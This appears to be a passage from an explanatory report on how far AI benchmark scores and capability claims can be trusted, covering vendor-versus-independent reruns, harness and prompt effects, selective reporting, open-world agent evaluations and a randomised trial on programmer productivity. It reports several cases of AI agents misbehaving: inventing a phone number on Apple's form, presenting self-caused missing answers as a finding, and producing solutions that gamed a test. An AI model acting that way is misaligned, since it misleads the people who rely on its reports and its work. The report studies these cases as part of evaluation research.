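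Some gaps on the same questions are bigger. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. That model is not in the table because Epoch compared only each developer's best. Epoch attributes the gap to different test settings, but says the exact cause is hard to trace because testers often don't report their prompts.

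An independent score can also be too low. Epoch gives no credit for a GPQA answer in the wrong format, and three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Those scores measure how well the models followed formatting instructions as much as how much science they knew.

A larger collection of reruns seems to show more exaggeration. Donahue's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project for the SPAR research fellowship, compares 194 pairs of scores, one from the developer and one from an outside tester running the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average. The project's home page (SPAR, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points and reports no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

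But the project's pages contradict each other. SPAR's *How We Built This* shows an example in which the developer's score was 83.7% and the outside score 83.5%, and calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average over-reporting, which cannot be true if the average is 5.0 points. Both figures could be right if "typical" meant the most common gap. For example, if four pairs in five had a gap of 0.2 points and the rest had a gap of about 24, the average would be 5.0, and the home page describes the gaps as skewed in that direction. Anyone quoting either number should read the project's paper first.

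Some of the gaps may come from mismatched comparisons. Donahue used language models to match names and settings across three databases, and the project's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models. If a developer reports a model's score at its highest reasoning setting, an outside tester uses a lower one, and the checks miss the mismatch, the difference counts as over-reporting.

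Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for exaggeration by building a statistical model that puts many benchmarks on one scale of ability. They then compared two estimates of each AI model's ability, one from nine benchmarks for which major developers had published results and one from ten for which those developers had not. If developers were training for their favourite tests or publishing selectively, the first estimate should be higher.

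They looked better by only 0.12 units, while the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. To see how often chance would produce such a gap, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random many times. On average, 22% of the random splits gave a gap at least that large, so the researchers found no significant evidence of gaming or strategic reporting.

The comparison behind that result covers 19 benchmarks, so it can miss a moderate effect. The method also estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores it uses to estimate the models' abilities. If every developer trained equally hard on a benchmark, the benchmark would look easier and the gaming would go undetected. Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors, so the company had an interest in the answer. But the code is public, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

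Most published scores have no counterpart to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 5,079 results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a popular test of general knowledge and reasoning, but only 12 of the models had both a developer's score and an outside one. Of the results, 104, or about 2%, included the minimum information needed to repeat the run.

### When the test conditions differ

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned and mostly keeps private. In December 2024, when the best earlier score was 2%, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April solved about 10% when Epoch tested it.

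Chance cannot plausibly explain a 15-point gap on a few hundred problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing or a different subset of the problems. If so, the 25% may have accurately reflected what o3 could do at great expense, but it was a poor guide for customers, who could not buy those conditions.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. According to Branford and Kraft's *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the two organisations had agreed to keep this quiet until the o3 announcement, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

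Epoch planned to write 50 more problems and give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions. Romer objected that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them, and predicted that the company would never allow an independent assessment. The prediction was wrong, since Epoch published its lower figure even though OpenAI had funded the benchmark. But the objection was sound, because a test is not fully independent if a company whose model is being tested has seen the questions.

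Epoch's result is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. A model that had memorised the solutions should also have done well on Epoch's test, unless Epoch used mostly new problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so the dispute is now useful mainly as a lesson about test conditions.

Astra's own launch produced a wider gap. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the organisation ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a model has to work out without instructions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both that score and one of 62.7%. ARC Prize ran both tests, so the gap is not due to who did the testing.

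The difference came from the harness. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The other harness used OpenAI features that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

Comparing 62.7% with 99.9% slightly understates the effect, because Astra got the lower score at its maximum reasoning effort and the higher one at a lower setting, "high". At "high", Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. Across six effort levels, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's features. The 96.7% came with reasoning effort set to "none". The better score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

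Either figure can be the right one to use. The 99.9% suits a reader who wants to know whether Astra can solve these games at all, or a company that plans to run it with OpenAI's features turned on. ARC Prize intends the standard harness for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same minimal interface. That interface may hold back some models more than others, as OpenAI had argued about GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, a few weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

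Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports wrongly mixed the two harnesses, comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard one. If OpenAI's settings would have tripled Sol's score, it would have reached about 23%. Constantin's title overstates the harness's role, though. Astra beat Sol by 62.7% to 7.8% when both used the standard harness, and would probably have won by a wide margin with OpenAI's settings too.

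A single instruction in the prompt can also make an independent score differ from the vendor's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In July 2026 it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on mathematics problems. It used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which only tells the model how to lay out its answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt. An outsider who left it out could have accused Z.ai of exaggerating.

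Before running its other tests, CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and on a mathematics competition. This order makes sense for any outside tester, because matching the vendor's figure under the vendor's conditions rules out the most likely mistakes before the tester changes the conditions or the tasks.

### Choosing which results to publish

A vendor's figures can all be reproducible and still give a misleading picture. CAISI (2026) reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its V4 Pro model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as leading American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own set it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

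The table shows CAISI's results for V4 Pro and for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that V4 Pro matched on DeepSeek's figures.

| Benchmark | Subject | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% |
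| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Programming | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro was level or ahead in mathematics and science, and behind in everything else. PortBench is private and ARC-AGI-2's test questions are nearly so, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. V4 Pro's weakness on these two tests might mean that its scores on public tests partly reflect familiarity with the questions. But it was also well behind on the hacking challenges, which came from a public website, so it may simply be better at science and mathematics than at longer practical tasks.

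CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. But it still had to choose the subjects and their weights. It weighted five subjects equally, and V4 Pro trailed in three of them. On mathematics and science alone, V4 Pro did not lag behind Opus 4.6. CAISI also ran the programming and hacking tests with a general-purpose harness, and V4 Pro might have scored higher with one made for it. The eight-month lag is an estimate for one reasonable mixture of tasks, made by an American agency judging a Chinese competitor.

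Similarly, Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI had, however, confirmed Z.ai's scores on the public science and mathematics tests.

Vendors can easily publish selectively because they have so few benchmarks in common. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in announcing 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A few, including GPQA-Diamond, were widely used, but a buyer could not have used most of the others to compare two companies' models from their announcements.

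These figures don't measure how much anyone exaggerated. Video models and programming models need different tests, and developers drop old benchmarks once every model does well on them. Baack and colleagues also left out the longer technical documents, where developers may report more results. They still conclude that companies use benchmarks in announcements more as flexible material for a story of progress than as standard measurements. Readers cannot correct for this selection without knowing how many tests the company ran, as with the vendor that published its best five benchmarks of twenty.

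Vendors also choose what to compare their models with. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an example from 2024. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI had since released a better version, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks that testers had run on both.

In the other example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, when it wrote out its reasoning step by step. The scores OpenAI gave for rival models came from tests without that step. Without it, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI disclosed its own method in the caption but did not make clear that the rivals had used a different one.

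Such comparisons remain common. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, sampled 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download and found that only eight developers had used one setup to rerun the models they compared against. Two language models classified the reports and a third settled disagreements, so the count may be slightly off, but it is low enough that a few errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

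A vendor can also test many versions of a model in private and publish the best result. In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by people's votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer.

If all 27 variants were equally good and their ratings differed only by chance, the top-rated one would lie about two standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of about 10 points, it would look about 20 points better than it was, even if every vote was honest. A rival that submitted one model would have no such advantage. Votes collected after the release would gradually correct the rating, but the news would already have reported the launch-day ranking.

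The variants may also have differed in real ways, and trying several versions before releasing the best is ordinary product development. In that case, the score is misleading only if customers get a different version from the one that earned it. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had left Meta by the time of the interview, but few outsiders would know more about the results.

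Llama 4 Maverick also has the largest gap in Epoch's GPQA comparison, at 2.8 points, though the gap was not statistically significant in Epoch's test. Rerunning a single benchmark is a poor way to detect a company that uses a different model for each benchmark, since every score might hold up when someone tests the version that produced it.

### Who gains from a high score, and who from a low one

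High scores bring a company customers, investors and publicity, but exaggerating them risks its reputation. In the comment Romer quotes, Glazer argued that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its own benchmark results. Romer replied that in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, a false claim only has to be believed long enough for the company to build an unbeatable lead.

The measured gaps fit a position between these views. Developers' scores are close to outsiders' on GPQA-Diamond, which anyone can rerun cheaply. The 15-point gap on FrontierMath, a private benchmark, involved a model that outsiders couldn't use for another four months. This suggests that companies are more careful when others can check their scores, but there are too few cases to be sure.

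Independent testers have interests too. Epoch has taken money from OpenAI for FrontierMath and from Google DeepMind for the study by Ho and colleagues, and CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China. But both have published results that went against those interests. Epoch published the low score for OpenAI's o3, and CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable downloadable model in the world when it was released.

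A vendor may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. If a test shows that a model can help people make weapons, the vendor may have to add expensive safeguards, delay the release or answer to regulators. It can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything, by putting less effort into eliciting the model's abilities or by setting a high bar for what counts as a significant effect.

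Chan accuses OpenAI of setting too high a threshold for statistical significance in an early study of whether GPT-4 could help people plan a biological attack. The study divided the work into five stages, from thinking of a threat to releasing it, and compared people with and without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 improved experts' performance at all five stages and students' at three, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect.

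OpenAI had corrected for running several tests at once. Testing five unrelated ideas gives five chances of a false alarm, so researchers usually demand stronger evidence for each, such as a 1% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Chan argues that the correction was wrong here because the five stages are parts of one task. When Chan added up the improvements, the total effect for people with some expertise was statistically significant.

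An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that GPT-4 improved performance at each of the five stages by 1.5 standard errors. A gap that large arises by chance about 13% of the time, so no stage would pass even the ordinary 5% test, let alone the stricter one. If the stages' results were independent, the combined improvement would be 3.4 standard errors, which would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

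But the same people worked on all the stages, and someone who did well at one probably did well at the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between stages, the combined improvement would be only 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance. Chan's method is better suited to judging whether the model helps with the whole task, but the strength of the evidence depends on that correlation.

OpenAI's correction is a standard way to avoid false alarms, and it makes sense for a company that wants to claim a benefit. In a safety study, missing a real effect is usually the worse mistake, and a stricter threshold for significance makes that mistake more likely. A result that is "not significant" in a small study is also compatible with a large effect, so the largest improvement that the data do not rule out is more useful to a regulator.

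Chan's criticism does not prove that OpenAI wanted a reassuring answer. OpenAI chose to run the study and disclosed enough for a critic to dispute its conclusion. GPT-4 is also long out of date. In the newer trial of novices on computer-based biology problems, the effect was so large that a statistical correction would hardly matter.

Vendors do not have an incentive to understate every dangerous ability, because some of them attract customers. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Security companies want that skill for defence. But Z.ai published no results for hacking or for how well its safeguards resist misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, and that it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop attacks.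 Z.ai may have had something to hide, or may have thought its customers were not interested.

Outsiders often need the vendor's help to measure a dangerous ability. CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards turned off so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. The public versions keep those safeguards on, so a tester with an ordinary account might get refusals and record a lower score.

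## When is a single documented case better evidence than a benchmark?

Refusals are one of several obstacles that can hold a benchmark score below what a model can do. An agent may also fail a web task because it hits a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out bots. If an agent could do 90% of a benchmark's tasks but CAPTCHAs stopped it on 40% of them, it would score about 54%. Nobody can stand by to help with hundreds of tasks each time a model takes the test, but in a single long test, somebody can solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent continue.

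Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to run more tests of this kind, which they call open-world evaluations. The evaluators give an agent one or a few long, messy real tasks and study its logs instead of relying on a score.

### Why a benchmark can be wrong in either direction

A benchmark task needs a precise description and an automatic way to grade the answer. The same two things let a developer train a model on many similar tasks, so its scores may rise faster than its usefulness. Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, is also a training platform. Another problem is that automatic grading accepts work that people would reject. Kapoor and colleagues cite research by the evaluation group METR, which found that software maintainers would reject many solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests.

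Benchmarks can understate ability because long tasks are too expensive to run in bulk. The group's first experiment cost about $1,000, and Anthropic's C compiler cost about $20,000. At those prices, a benchmark of 100 tasks would cost between $100,000 and $2 million for each model tested.

An average is also a poor measure of the best an agent can do. Early warning depends on knowing the best case, because what an agent can do today only with a generous budget and some help may soon be cheap and common. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on open Erdős problems was only 3%, but its successes included two conjectures that nobody had settled before. Kapoor and colleagues say they aim to find the upper bound of what agents can do, but one success shows only that the bound is at least that high, and one failure leaves it unknown.

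They use five dimensions to tell open-world evaluations from benchmarks.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A closed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Also to get past incidental obstacles |
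| Method of evaluation | One aggregate figure | Close reading of the agent's logs |

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. The C compiler evaluation counts even though the agents worked in a closed environment. GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, may or may not count, depending on the grader. OpenAI designed it for human experts to grade, but a popular version uses a language model instead.

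Kapoor and colleagues admit that open-world evaluations have serious limits. Other groups can't repeat a run exactly, and with only a few runs, chance differences can be larger than the differences between agents, so the method is unsuitable for ranking models. A best case is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Judging the work takes experts and time, and even experts can miss things in logs that run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). When humans help, it is harder to tell what the agent did itself. The internet also changes, so an agent may find an answer online this year that was not there last year. They therefore want open-world evaluations to supplement benchmarks, which remain better for claims about success rates and comparisons between models.

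### The app that reached the App Store

The paper comes from CRUX, a collaboration of 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry. For its first experiment, CRUX asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Besides the coding, which was the easy part, the agent had to obtain signing certificates, put a privacy policy online, prepare screenshots, fill in Apple's questionnaires and deal with Apple's reviewers, all steps that coding benchmarks leave out.

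The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, running in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had its own virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. Kapoor and colleagues defined success as publishing the app, and they counted how often a person had to step in. They first did two rehearsals without submitting anything to Apple. Setup took about eight hours of human work and cost about $50.

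In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules or a crash in the harness. One of these, for example, involved a security dialog that blocks simulated mouse clicks. The fifth was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it could not find login details the team had already given it. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored access key and continued without logging in.

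Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that treating the crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgment call. Someone who wants to buy the agent and harness together could reasonably count two avoidable interventions.

The total cost of about $1,000 is also easy to misread, because writing and submitting the app cost $25 and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. The team had set the agent to check every five minutes, which comes to 2,880 checks over ten days at an average of about 34 cents each. At the harness's usual interval of 30 minutes and the same average price, the checks would have cost about $160. Partway through, the agent began, without prompting, to hand the checks to subagents and keep shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

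The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction. It had asked for help with the login details but not with the phone number. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team didn't notice until it read the logs later. The team had told the agent that it was under evaluation and that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged the invention. A test that recorded only whether the app was published would have missed the invented number.

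The experiment shows that an agent can take a simple app through Apple's process with very little help. It is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would succeed, because one success in one run is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as low as 5%. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection. Apple's approval is also weak evidence of quality, because the published screenshots had visible formatting errors.

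One documented case was enough for Apple to act on, and the team told the company about the result four weeks before publishing it. After paying the set-up cost once, a spammer could produce apps for about $25 each, plus the cost of checking on them. Apple still requires a person to set up the developer account and start each public release, which would slow the spammer down.

### A compiler and a browser from the vendors

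Early in 2026, two companies published larger demonstrations of their own. At Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini used a team of Claude agents to write a C compiler. At Cursor, which sells a coding tool, Wilson Lin used hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write a web browser. The table gives the details that Kapoor and colleagues collected.

| | Anthropic's C compiler | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|
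| Length | Two weeks | One week |
| Cost | About $20,000 | About 3 billion tokens, or $10,000–50,000 |
| Reported result | Compiled the Linux kernel, several other large programs and the game Doom; passed 99% of a standard set of difficult tests | Over a million lines of code, including a new engine for drawing web pages, which worked on simple real sites |
| Known weaknesses | Produced slower programs than GCC, the standard free compiler, with GCC's optimisation turned off; at around 100,000 lines, fixing one bug broke other features | Far from production quality |
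| Human role during the run | Monitoring | None after the set-up |

Because both companies put the code online, outsiders could try it. The first problem users reported with the compiler was titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the tiny program that beginners write first. A user of the browser's code reported that it failed to build, with 32 errors, and had no stable version to fall back on.

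These reports are selected failures and need the same care as selected successes. A compiler that can handle the Linux kernel can translate a two-line program, so the "Hello world" failure probably came from how the compiler was installed. It doesn't undermine the claim about the kernel, but it does count against the idea that the compiler was ready for ordinary users. The browser report is more damaging because a program that fails to build can't run, although it might have built a day earlier. Even without these reports, the evidence for the compiler is stronger, because anyone can run the standard tests or try to compile the kernel, while the browser's million lines of code may be a sign of waste.

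The human role is harder to judge than the table suggests. People left the agents to work on their own, but they had chosen tasks that come with detailed specifications, and the compiler's agents had existing tests to check their work against. In a similar project at Cloudflare, an engineer used Claude to rebuild a popular web framework for about $1,100. Outside programmers pointed out that the project relied heavily on existing tests and tools.

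The browser project also depended on how the agents were organised. When all the agents had equal standing, together they got about as much done as two or three agents would, and introducing a hierarchy fixed this. The demonstrations are good evidence that agents can build large programs when skilled people choose a well-specified task and design the organisation, but weaker evidence about what agents would do with a vague request from an ordinary customer.

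### When experts grade the work by hand

Models that lead on benchmarks can still fall short when people read their work closely. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Epoch also gave six models, including these two, tasks from its own office and graded the results against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met that standard.

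In a similar test a month earlier, the previous versions of the two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Astra was then slightly ahead on the index, by 166 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The overall score hid differences within the index, where Astra led in mathematics and Fable in software engineering.

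The errors behind an average grade are often more informative than the grade itself. When asked to run a pilot experiment on some AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Most of its work on the task might have been competent, but anyone who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion. Hong and colleagues say that any of these pieces of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had handed it in.

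These averages deserve some caution. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's October test used 11 tasks. A model that did two of them perfectly while its rival failed them completely would lead by 18 points even if the two were equal on the other nine. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and now partly automates that work. If it keeps removing tasks that models master, the average will understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. The scores are still better evidence than the index for an organisation that does similar work, because the people who would use the results set the standard.

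The gap between a good score and good work was wider in a study of AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents have beaten human experts at research tasks with a fixed target, such as making a small language model train faster. Choosing what to investigate is a different skill that automatic graders can't score.

Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. Acceptance is weak evidence of capability, partly because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in, and partly because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

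Kirgis and colleagues therefore used the questions behind two unpublished papers, whose answers the agents could not look up. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works on tables has drifted from what the model was built for. The papers' own authors graded the results. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, further credit for experiments and full internet access.

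The authors rejected both AI papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature and done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents lacked judgment. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six ideas, dropped them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then argued that no detector of that kind could work. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

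Two failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, so the count alone is weak evidence. The logs make the result more persuasive, because an agent that gives up on its best idea after a few hours is likely to do the same on other open-ended questions. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, it also ran weak experiments and made no original contribution. Unlike the Claude agents, it spent its money too fast, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

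The two graders were not neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the same questions, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon reach runaway self-improvement. Still, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have ruled them out before review, and the agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

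A separate test with an objective measure supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Both studies used models that now have successors, so the results describe what agents did in mid-2026 and don't establish a limit on what agents can do.

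### What separates a documented case from an anecdote

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations to people who run open-world evaluations:

- State which ability the test measures and what would follow from a success.
- Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did.
- Analyse the logs and publish them.
- Monitor the agent while it works, perhaps with a second agent.
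- Rehearse first, to find faults in the set-up.
- Report the cost.

Monitoring might have caught the invented phone number before it reached Apple. But the list does not explicitly include setting the task beforehand or reporting every run, and without those two steps, a thoroughly documented case can still be a selected one.

Fixing the task in advance stops a presenter from choosing the goal to suit the result. The agent that failed to build a detector switched to arguing that no detector could exist. Because the question was already on record, the graders could see the switch and judge the argument, which one of them called a "proof by example" fallacy.

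Reporting every run shows readers how many attempts were made, which a selected success leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues disclose five runs, including two pilots whose papers they thought too poor to send to the experts. The app experiment had one full run after two rehearsals, so its success was not picked from many attempts. CRUX has also published both a striking success and a striking failure, which suggests that it doesn't hold back either kind of result, though that is only two studies.

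Logs let other people check an account of a case and find things its authors did not think to look for. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than those they did not. They released the logs for the personas task so that critics could check them, but withheld the logs for the other task because the human paper was still unpublished. For now, outsiders largely have to trust their account of that task.

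A record of how people intervened can reverse the conclusion readers draw from a case. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and others tested whether two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents produced solutions that gamed the test. Claude Code succeeded when people guided it, and its network could also carry out kinds of computation that were not in its training. If the write-up had left out the guidance, readers would have credited Claude Code with something it had failed to do alone.

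## Did AI make programmers faster?

The claim that AI makes programmers faster is an uplift claim. Even a complete log of an agent's work can't settle it, because the log doesn't include how long the same job would have taken without AI. Programmers have estimated how much time they save, researchers have run randomised trials, and AI companies have published figures on how much code their systems write. These sources have disagreed, sometimes even about whether AI speeds programmers up or slows them down.

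Early experiments found that AI tools made programmers faster. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reports that developers using GitHub's Copilot assistant finished a coding exercise 55–56% faster in GitHub's own experiment, and that a trial at Google found a 21% speedup. Both companies sell AI coding tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) points out that GitHub's exercise was to write a very basic web server. That is unlike most programming work, and it probably resembles much of the code the models learned from.

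### A trial on the developers' own work

Becker and colleagues at METR tested AI on real programming work. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were defined beforehand, developers couldn't look more productive by splitting one into several, which can distort studies that count finished tasks or lines of code. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported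 their own times, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

The trial measured the change in time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A plus sign therefore means tasks took longer with AI, and a minus sign means they took less time. The table applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time | An hour-long task becomes |
|---|---|---|
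| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The 95% interval around the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, or from 61 to 83 minutes for a task that would take an hour without AI. The trial is therefore strong evidence that these developers did not get the speedup they expected, but weak evidence about the size of the slowdown. The estimate also depends on a correction for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the difference in average times from 34% to 19%.

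METR (2025) considered mentioning only the developers' overestimate of AI's benefit in the title of its main chart, because the evidence for it was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. Even if AI had increased task time by only 2%, the developers' estimate of a 20% reduction would have been off by 22 percentage points. METR kept the slowdown in the title because it was a real, measured effect.

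The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe directly because a developer does each task only once.

### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown:

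- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The researchers found evidence against six explanations, including cheating and the use of outdated models, but the evidence about the other ten was unclear. They caution that the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly. They also expect that AI could speed up people who are starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code.

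One participant, Domenic Denicola, maintains jsdom, a program that imitates much of a web browser. Denicola did 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed. The AI didn't follow the project's style despite many examples in neighbouring files, and got stuck in loops over trivial errors. A Gemini model kept adding a constant that isn't in the official web specification. One AI-allowed task took over four hours instead of the 30 minutes Denicola had estimated. Denicola wondered whether METR had been unlucky in which tasks the coin flips assigned to AI, but decided that the average over many tasks was a better guide, because the estimates had been both too high and too low, with and without AI.

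The same account suggests why slower work can feel faster. Getting an agent to write many similar tests turned a dull job into a game, which Denicola enjoyed more but did not think was quicker. Consistent with this, the screen recordings show that developers allowed to use AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and sitting idle.

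Denicola expected larger gains from running several agents in parallel, which the trial was not set up to measure. By the end of 2025, many developers were working that way.

### When developers refused to work without AI

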